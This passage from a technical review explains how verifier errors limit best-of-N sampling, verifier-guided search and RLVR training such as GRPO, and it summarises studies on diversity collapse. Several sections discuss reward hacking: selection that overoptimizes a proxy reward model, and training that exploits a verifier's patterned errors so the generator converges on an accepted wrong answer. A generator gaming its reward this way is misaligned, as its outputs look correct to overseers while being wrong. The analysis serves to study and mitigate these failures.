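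An average solve rate can hide problems that a model rarely solves. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of the 128.

A verifier's average reliability on a task can also overstate its reliability on unusual candidates. Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct, but only 1% of those with an unfamiliar method are, since most departures from a working method fail. With the error rates in the table, 89% of all accepted answers are correct, but only 15% of accepted answers with an unfamiliar method are. Applying the same error rates to unfamiliar methods is optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject more correct answers as problems get harder.

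### False acceptances limit precision, and false rejections cost draws

A natural response to rare correct answers is to draw more candidates. Consider a system that draws N candidates, returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. Let s be the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct answer is

verifier precision × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

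The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches the verifier's precision but can't exceed it. At a base rate of 1%, a system using the verifier in the table returns a correct answer 7% of the time with ten candidates and 15% with 50 or more. With 500 candidates, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct, but the system returns a correct answer only 15% of the time.

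False acceptances do less harm when N is small. They lower the success rate by at most N × f, so with f = 0.0001 and 100 candidates, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

False rejections have a milder effect than false acceptances. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, everything it accepts is correct, but rejecting correct answers means more draws. A system that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an answer needs 1/s draws on average, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given draw (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*). If 1% of generated answers are correct, the system needs an average of 100 draws with a perfect verifier and 1,000 with one that rejects every wrong answer and 90% of correct ones.

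Agrawal and colleagues prove this asymmetry for best-of-N, but they consider each type of error separately. When a verifier makes both, false rejections also lower the limit, because they remove correct answers from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones in it. If the verifier in the table rejected half of the correct answers instead of a tenth, its precision at a base rate of 1% would fall from 15% to 9%.

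Proof checkers avoid this problem because their false acceptance rate is practically zero, so the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this exception in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), where they questioned whether a weak model could match a strong one by making repeated attempts. They let models write short programs until one passed the unit tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that had passed.

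Programs from weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than some weaker models' programs that had passed the original tests. Those weaker models cannot catch up by making more attempts, because their success rate cannot exceed their verifier's precision.

This result is compatible with the finding that strong generators make errors that are harder to detect. Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate rises with the generator's ability on three programming benchmarks. Precision can still be higher for a strong generator because it makes fewer errors. With m = 0.1, precision is 89% if the generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Precision is 98% if the generator is right 90% of the time, even if the verifier accepts 20% of its wrong answers.

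### How verifiers lose unusual correct answers

False rejections only mean that the generator has to produce more candidates, unless the verifier rejects some kinds of correct answers more often than others. Suppose that 9% of a generator's candidates are correct answers of a common kind and 1% are correct but unusual, and that the verifier accepts 95% of the common kind and 20% of the unusual kind. The accepted common answers then amount to 8.55% of the original candidates and the accepted unusual ones to 0.2%, so verification reduces the unusual share of correct answers from 10% to about 2%.

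The overall false rejection rate in this example is 12.5%, which few developers would worry about. Drawing more candidates produces more accepted answers of both kinds but leaves their proportions unchanged. A system that returns one accepted answer will therefore rarely return an unusual one, however many candidates it draws. If the verifier rejects every unusual answer, drawing more candidates doesn't help.

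The loss matters most on problems that only an unusual method can solve. On these problems, only 1% of the generated answers are correct, and the verifier rejects 80% of those. It also accepts 5% of the incorrect answers, so only about 4% of the answers it accepts are correct.

Stroebl and colleagues thought a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but they were unsure whether this happens in practice. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) provides evidence that it does, drawn from the review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal Bench, which tests AI agents on practical computer work. It reports that tests commonly fit the test writer's own solution so closely that any other correct approach fails. Some tests check that a program uses a particular library, and others reject an amount because it includes a dollar sign. This usually happens because the test writer worked backwards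 from one solution instead of deriving the tests from the instructions. The evidence is testimony from experienced reviewers, and Bercovich gives no rate.

To check suspicious tests, Bercovich suggests telling the agent which method to use and seeing whether it passes. If it still fails, the tests may be at fault. If it passes, the tests accept that method, but they might still reject another valid one. To find other valid methods, Bercovich recommends running many agents and reading what they tried, since test writers seldom foresee them all.

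Checking an answer against a stored reference causes similar trouble when the reference is incomplete. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a training problem that asks for two values, a and 1/b, but whose reference answer contains only the second. A strict matching rule would reject a student who gave both.

False rejections do more damage when a verifier guides a search, because a solution has to pass a selection at every step. If a sound line of reasoning has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent selections, it passes all ten 35% of the time. If the chance is 70%, as it might be for an unfamiliar approach, it passes all ten less than 3% of the time.

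*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter generators and measured how often at least one finished solution was correct.

The search was better with a single finished solution per problem. On school mathematics, with a process reward model, it led by more than 20 percentage points. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about five points behind. On the hardest level of the competition problems, a search guided by a model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer led by 7 points with one solution but trailed by 24 points with 32 solutions. It trailed by 33 points when training had not included problems of that level.

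In 77–89% of the failed searches, the generator produced at least one partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but at some step the verifier discarded every such partial solution. Yu, Li and Wang identified these partial solutions by having the generator complete each one 4 or 16 times, so they will have missed some. Their comparison also gives repeated sampling an advantage by counting a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, when a real system would still have to pick out the correct one.

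### Answers that appear only after many attempts

When a generator fails repeatedly and then produces an answer that the verifier accepts, the failures are evidence against that answer. They don't make the last attempt worse than the others, but they suggest that the problem is hard for this generator. The rarer its correct answers are, the more likely it is that an accepted answer is wrong.

Rao and colleagues put this into a formula for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Its acceptance rate is p + (1 − p)f. If one attempt in N has passed, the natural estimate of the acceptance rate is 1/N, and the corresponding estimate of the base rate is

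p = (1/N − f) / (1 − f), or zero if this is negative.

With f = 0.05, one pass in two attempts implies a 5% chance that the accepted answer is wrong. One pass in five implies 21%, and one in ten implies 47%. With one pass in 20, false acceptances alone would explain the pass, so the estimated chance of error is 100%. An estimate from one success is crude, but Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected chance of error rises with the number of attempts, N, if all base rates are equally likely beforehand.

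To test the prediction, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answers matched the stored ones. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three people with doctorates in mathematics judged 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

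| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the one between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. A solution with the right final answer counted as wrong if its reasoning was unsound, so someone who needs only the answer would find fewer errors. Only one mathematician judged each solution, so it is unknown how often the mathematicians would have disagreed. The two models rated far fewer solutions as wrong, so a second check by such a model would probably have missed at least half of the errors the mathematicians found.

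In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the stored answers with "0". The generator matched the false answer in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% with 16. More attempts produced more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that the verifier accepted, which matters for developers who train on whatever passes. The method Rao and colleagues propose stops after two attempts and, if both fail, shows the generator the right answer and asks it to write a sound solution. This avoids the long search but requires an answer key, which nobody has for an open problem.

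Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and tried penalties of up to 8 for a faulty program that passed the tests. Even ignoring the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the tasks still unsolved by then were the ones most likely to produce a faulty program that passed. For some weak models and high penalties, it was best to make no attempts at all.

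### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

If a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, sampling more of them on a given problem cannot lower the success rate, which rises towards its limit. Scored best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because the result depends increasingly on the very highest scores, where a reward model may be least reliable.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for true quality, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger, even though the proxy score kept rising. Let d measure how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard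 quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak.

More training data for the proxy raises this peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact law is uncertain, but a linear relationship fitted badly.

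These curves describe the rise and fall without explaining it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of k scores is roughly

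μ + σ√(2 ln k).

The mean matters most when k is small. As k grows, the second term takes over, and the group with the more widely spread scores wins. This gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls |
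| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

The case of an early rise and later fall is reward hacking. If c stands for correct and w for wrong answers, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.3, n* is about 260. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a hundred candidates are too many or too few.

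This estimate leaves out the base rate, which matters a great deal when correct answers are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 candidates contain about ten correct answers and 990 wrong ones. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, the highest-scoring wrong answer would on average score 1.7 standard deviations above the highest-scoring correct one, because there are so many more wrong answers. A reward model has to score correct answers high enough to offset this gap before the top-scoring candidate is likely to be correct.

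Yano and colleagues compared their theory with the scores six reward models gave to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination leads to reward hacking.

They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. The system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops if the other distribution is wider and the number of candidates has passed both the estimated n* and a minimum of 32. With a reward model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved computation. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more candidates kept helping.

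The rule is least suited to problems where correct answers are rare. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being correct, a set of 32 will include a correct one only about 28% of the time. In most cases, both fitted distributions would describe wrong answers, so the estimate of n* would be meaningless.

Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. Some reinforcement learning systems encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since poor prediction is a sign of novelty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize novelty instead. They train a network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network's prediction error is large for atypical answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring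 one.

With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy on school mathematics and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Both methods lost more accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the predictor's training data. Ordinary best-of-N fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and best-of-N with the penalty fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best on these tasks, with accuracy peaking at 22.9% and still at 22.1% at N = 512.

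An earlier method keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the generator's usual output. Yu, Wu and Block criticise it for blocking better answers that are slightly unusual. Their penalty depends on the individual answer, so a mildly unusual one with a high score can still be selected. But it lowers the score of any answer the predictor rates as atypical, whether or not the answer is correct. This helps on benchmarks where most high-scoring unusual answers are wrong. Accuracy there can rise even if the unusual correct answers disappear, because a common correct answer counts just as much.

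## Does training against a verifier narrow what a generator produces?

Researchers have repeatedly found that a generator trained against a verifier succeeds more often on its first attempt but produces a smaller range of solutions. In most of their experiments, the verifier was an answer key or a proof checker, so verifier errors probably explain little of the reduced range.

### How a generator learns from verdicts

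In RLVR, the training problems have answers that a program can check. A popular algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
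4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight answers receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem.

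The algorithm can only reinforce answers that the generator produces. A correct method that appears in most groups is reinforced far more often than one that appears in one group in a hundred, even if the rarer method works just as well.

### Why a yes-or-no reward ignores variety

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, a generator's average reward is the share of its answers that are correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this does not determine a single best generator. If a problem has three correct answers, a generator that always gives the first one earns the maximum reward, and so does one that gives all three equally often.

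One of these perfect generators, the filtered model, is the original generator, or base model, with all incorrect outputs removed and the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. If a(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, and A is the total probability of all correct answers, the filtered model gives each correct answer probability a(y)/A and each wrong answer zero. Anyone with a perfect verifier can sample from the filtered model without training by drawing answers from the base model until the verifier accepts one. Training is a way to get the same result on the first draw.

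Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q over answers, it is

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/a(y)],

which is zero if q equals a and grows as q favours answers that were rare before. Training then tries to maximise

share of correct answers − β × KL(q‖a),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Correct answers therefore keep their relative odds, and as β approaches zero, q approaches the filtered model. The right β depends on the base model. To reach 90% correct answers, β has to be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

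In theory, then, even a tiny penalty preserves variety, but a real generator may be unable to represent the best distribution. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it would have to coordinate its choices at every step to give each correct answer exactly the right probability. Memorising one correct answer is much easier. If training cannot reach the filtered model, a small β favours whichever model it can reach that is correct most often.

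Dymetman illustrates this with a problem that has five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right half the time. The table compares the filtered model with two imperfect alternatives.

| Distribution | Probabilities of the three correct answers | Total correct | KL from base | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
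|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Varied | 19%, 41%, 33% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 5%, 5%, 88% | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model has the highest score in both columns. If the generator can't represent it, the varied distribution scores higher than the concentrated one at β = 0.1, but lower at β = 0.01. The concentrated distribution's correctness is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence is 0.78 higher, so the two score equally at β = 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Below that value, the gain of five percentage points in correctness outweighs the near loss of two correct answers. Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

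In a second example, Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol using only the one before it. With β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different symbol in the middle, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, had almost no probability left.

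This model was too simple to represent the filtered model, a limitation that may be less severe for a large language model. But when Dymetman removed the limitation by letting the model see both earlier symbols, training with a very small β still left it repeating one answer almost every time. The steep early reward for correctness pushed the model towards that answer before it could get close to the filtered model. Starting from a model already trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem.

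Training can also eliminate correct answers by chance. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a generator with 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct ones that started out equally likely. With unlimited samples per update, the groups would stay equally likely. With 8, 16 or 32 samples, one group got slightly more reinforcement by chance, which made it more likely to appear in the next update, and the gap widened, generally more so with fewer samples.

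They then ran 900 simulations, some of which started with groups of unequal size. In 92% of them, one group became so rare within 1,000 updates that it was expected to produce fewer than one response per update. Only 2.6% of these groups recovered within the next 200 updates, because the algorithm cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled. The simulation treats every response as separate, whereas in a neural network reinforcing one solution also affects similar ones, so the rates in real training may be quite different.

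### Can trained models solve fewer problems?

A generator can lose some of its methods and still solve the same problems, as long as it keeps one working method for each. Pass@k measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so a drop at large k suggests that it can no longer solve some of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but fewer at large k. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not extend a model's reasoning ability and mainly helps it find solutions it could already produce in fewer attempts.

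Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurement but dispute the conclusion. They argue that most updates in standard training come from problems the model can already solve. These updates cannot raise pass@k at large k, but they still concentrate the model on fewer solutions.

The argument starts from how quickly pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. If a generator solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. If one of eight attempts succeeds and we take that rate at face value, p = 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is then (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15, so raising p would barely improve pass@256.

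A problem solved once in eight attempts may be much harder than that result suggests. Yuan and colleagues allow for this by treating all values of p as equally likely beforehand and averaging over those that fit the observed result. Even then, the expected benefit to pass@256 is about 32 times greater for a problem with no successes than for a problem with one.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 7,500 competition problems. It went through the set 20 times (20 epochs), making eight attempts at each problem every time. During training, the share of problems on which it got at least seven of the eight attempts right rose from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, its success rate kept rising on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on new problems of the same type.

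The next table gives the average results on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Pass@256 fell by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while pass@1 was rising fast. It fell by another 4.6 points in the last 15 epochs, while pass@1 gained only 0.4 points. Stopping early would have prevented only about half of the loss in pass@256.

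Yuan and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Sampling noise makes such counts hard to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some problems would seem to change status even without training.

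A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained separate copies of the model, each learning only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. The copy that learned only from problems with no successes had a higher pass@256 than the base model on both harder benchmarks. Copies that learned from problems with more successes tended to lose more.

In GRPO, a generator learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every answer gets the same reward and subtracting the group average leaves zero. Yuan and colleagues instead gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Each update therefore made the failed answers less probable and moved that probability to answers the model had not yet tried.

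This result weakens the claim that training on a verifier's verdicts cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't refute everything Yue and colleagues said. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether it "can" solve a problem depends on the number of attempts. A rise in pass@256 might mean that solutions the base model would have found in 2,000 attempts now turn up in 200. That would let a user with a limited number of attempts solve more problems, but it would not be evidence of a new kind of reasoning. The experiments also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

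Yuan and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method that weights each problem by its expected benefit and skips problems the model already solves often. On OlympiadBench, this method reached 37.1% at pass@1, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and 78.5% at pass@256, the same as the base model. The method also gives correct answers a smaller reward than usual, which by itself reduces the loss of coverage. Using only the smaller reward and stopping after five epochs gave 36.3% at pass@1 and 77.4% at pass@256, so a developer can get most of the benefit from those two changes.

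### Choosing between accuracy and coverage

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to how training measures a generator's distance from its target. The paper takes the filtered model as the explicit target and compares two ways of measuring that distance.

Reverse KL divergence averages over the answers that the generator gives. It imposes a large penalty if the generator gives answers that are rare or absent in the target, but hardly any for leaving out some of the correct ones. Forward KL divergence averages over the answers in the target, so it imposes a large penalty if the generator neglects any correct answer, but tolerates some wrong ones. RLVR with a drift penalty is mathematically equivalent to minimising the reverse kind, with a slightly softened version of the filtered model as the target. (The softening is necessary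 because the reverse divergence from the filtered model itself is infinite for any generator that is ever wrong.)

Kruszewski and colleagues measure how far a generator is from a target distribution, using a family of measures with a setting, α, that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. In one of their examples, a problem has three possible answers, and the target gives the two correct ones, the first and third, a probability of 50% each. One generator spreads its answers almost evenly over all three and is right 66% of the time. Another gives the first answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, so it is right 90% of the time. The even generator is closer to the target when α = 0, but the more accurate one is closer when α = 0.5.

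In training, α determines how the reward for a correct answer depends on how often the generator already gives it. Before some adjustments, the reward is

(target probability / current probability)^(1−α) − 1,

with an upper limit of 10. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero, so its reward is −1. With α = 0.25, a correct answer that the generator gives four times too rarely earns 1.83, while one that it gives four times too often earns −0.65. With α = 0.999, both earn almost exactly zero. The reward then distinguishes only right from wrong, as in ordinary RLVR.

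The researchers tested this on formal proofs, with Lean as the verifier. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs, trained it on about 10,000 problems, and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 new problems.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
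| GRPO with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Training with GRPO reduced coverage by 5.5 points. False acceptances can't explain the loss, because Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs. The base model overtook the GRPO-trained model at around 16 attempts per problem. Training made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the model could no longer solve others within 256 attempts. The trained model also used a narrower range of known theorems, and for one problem it wrote the same proof 16 times in a row.

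No method in the table is best in both columns, so a developer has to decide how much first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) to give up for coverage (pass@256). Lowering α from 0.999 to 0.96 reduces pass@1 by about two points and raises pass@256 by 4.5, but lowering it further to 0.25 reduces pass@1 by another 7.6 points and raises pass@256 by only 2.5. With 200 test problems, 2.5 points is five problems, and the results between these settings are uneven (α = 0.97 gave a pass@256 of only 81.5%), so 0.96 isn't necessarily the best setting elsewhere.

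High pass@1 is preferable for someone who will run the generator once, without a verifier. If the user can check hundreds of candidates automatically, high pass@256 is preferable, because a proof that appears once in 256 attempts is as useful as one that appears every time, apart from the extra sampling and checking needed to find it.

Kruszewski and colleagues also show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own accepted answers, minimises forward KL. In theory this should protect variety better than GRPO does, but the model trains on a fixed set of answers, which it can memorise. Narrowing can also happen without reinforcement learning. The coverage of Cobbe and colleagues' generator shrank when they fine-tuned it for too long on example solutions, without any verifier.

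### When one method takes over

In the experiments described so far, concentration reduced coverage but left first-attempt accuracy intact. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that it can eventually destroy accuracy too. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five common variants of RLVR. Accuracy improved for a while and then, in many runs, fell abruptly.

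Huang and colleagues base their explanation on strategies, which they define as groups of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. In a test on mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched methods that a person would recognise as different. They prove that when solutions are long and the learning rate is small, training will very probably concentrate almost all of the probability for a problem on a single strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy on a varied set of problems. If training continues long enough, the model is left with too few strategies to maintain its accuracy, which has to fall.

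A fixed drift penalty cannot always prevent this narrowing. In the earlier argument about the filtered model, all correct answers earned the same reward, but two methods may succeed at different rates. Suppose a model initially uses two methods equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 60%. The filtered model would use them in a ratio of 3 to 2. But if training can only shift probability between the methods, and not from wrong solutions to right ones within each method, the best ratio is e^(0.3/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. That is 20 to 1 when β = 0.1 and about 400 to 1 when β = 0.05. The model then rarely uses the less reliable method, so it rarely solves problems that only that method can solve.

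Huang and colleagues expect some runs to avoid collapse, and Yuan and colleagues saw pass@1 level off over 20 epochs without a crash. The requirement for several strategies also doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where many problems share the same few answers. On GPQA, where each question has four options, concentration need not reduce accuracy.

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Mesh Learning. Before training, another language model writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem, and the generator tries all four. A second penalty slows any method that is gaining probability faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got 56.7% of its answers right, compared with 43.3% for the best of the ordinary variants. The suggested methods alone gave GRPO no advantage, so most of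 the gain seems to come from balancing the methods. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems, but Mesh Learning also did better on other mathematics, science and programming tests.

### Replaying old solutions and changing parameters at random

A developer can save examples of correct solutions before training, in case the model stops producing them and training can no longer reinforce them. Li and colleagues drew 128 solutions per training problem from the base model, discarded the wrong ones and stored up to three that differed most from each other. During training, they showed the model a stored solution again only if the model had become less likely to produce it than at the start.

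They tested this on two small Qwen models and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. For the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, pass@1 was 36.7% before training, 37.9% after GRPO and 41.2% after GRPO with replay. The corresponding pass@8 scores were 59.9%, 60.2% and 61.1%. Constantly replaying every stored solution did worse than GRPO on both measures, probably because it held the model too close to its starting point. Eight attempts are too few to reveal the losses that Yue and colleagues measured, and replay can't recover a method that the base model never used in its 128 answers.

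Li and colleagues also tested methods that reward variety directly, and one result shows that measuring diversity without quality can mislead. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 99% of the equations in one method's answers were unique, compared with 51% for the base model, but pass@1 fell from 20.9% to 5.3%.

Evolution strategies make copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's parameters, and score the copies by how often the verifier accepts their answers. They then move the original model towards the changes that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO using equal compute and 32 random changes per update. GRPO gained more at pass@1, but evolution strategies did better at pass@16 and pass@32, and on average they beat the base model on all three measures. Among models trained on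 school mathematics, GRPO fell below the base model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Ba and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies have broader coverage because the copies of the model differ from one another. For a given average success rate, a group of models is more likely to include one that solves a problem when their individual rates differ. But training produces a single model, and the researchers' proof that it keeps this advantage holds only under certain conditions. They also trained models with one method and then the other, to combine GRPO's accuracy with the broader coverage of evolution strategies.

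These studies used different models, benchmarks and values of k, so they don't establish which remedy is best. For a developer who already uses GRPO, stopping training earlier and skipping problems that the model reliably solves are the easiest changes to try first, because replay requires many extra samples and evolution strategies replace the whole training algorithm.

### Training on a verifier that makes mistakes

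Even a remedy that reproduced the filtered model perfectly would preserve only the outputs the verifier accepts. The harm from the verifier's errors depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose first that they are random, so that the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability f and rejects any correct answer with probability m. If a generator is right with probability p, its average reward is

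p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p.

As long as m and f add up to less than 1, a higher p means a higher average reward. With f = 0.05 and m = 0.1, raising p by 10 percentage points raises the average reward by 8.5 points. With f and m both at 0.3, the same increase in p raises it by 4 points. Random errors therefore make learning slower and noisier but don't change its direction, so an imperfect verifier can be good enough for training.

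Several research groups have found gains from RLVR even with very few examples or faulty rewards. Yuan and colleagues think formatting explains part of these gains. A typical mathematics verifier looks for a final answer inside a box, and a base model often solves the problem but puts the answer in the wrong place. Training teaches it to use the box, which raises the score without improving its reasoning. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's results improved on every benchmark. Comparisons that use a strict format may therefore exaggerate what training adds.

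Patterned errors are more dangerous because training can exploit them. If the verifier in Dymetman's five-answer example also accepted the fourth answer, which is wrong, the base model would give an accepted answer 75% of the time and a correct one 50% of the time, so two-thirds of its accepted answers would be correct. But training could produce a generator that always gives the fourth answer, which would earn the maximum reward and never be right. The fourth answer is also the accepted answer the base model gives most often, so it has an advantage over each correct one if training concentrates on a single answer.

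The verifier's measured error rate, f, also changes during training. In this example, the verifier at first accepts one of the two wrong answers, the fourth, and rejects the fifth. Once training has eliminated the fifth, the verifier accepts every wrong answer that remains. Developers who measured f on the base model's outputs would greatly underestimate it for the trained model.

The risk is greatest on hard problems. When only one answer in a group of eight is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible for that group size. With the error rates used earlier (f = 0.05 and m = 0.1), if 1% of the generator's answers are correct, only 15% of the accepted ones are, so most of these large advantages would go to wrong answers. In Rao and colleagues' experiment with false stored answers, more attempts per problem produced more matches with those answers, which suggests the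 same danger.

When false rejections follow a pattern, so that the verifier never accepts a certain valid method, the training target excludes that method, and neither forward KL nor a drift penalty will restore it to its original share. Learning only from problems where no attempt was accepted could make this worse, because some of those problems will have a wrong stored answer or an overly strict test, and the updates on them would suppress correct solutions.

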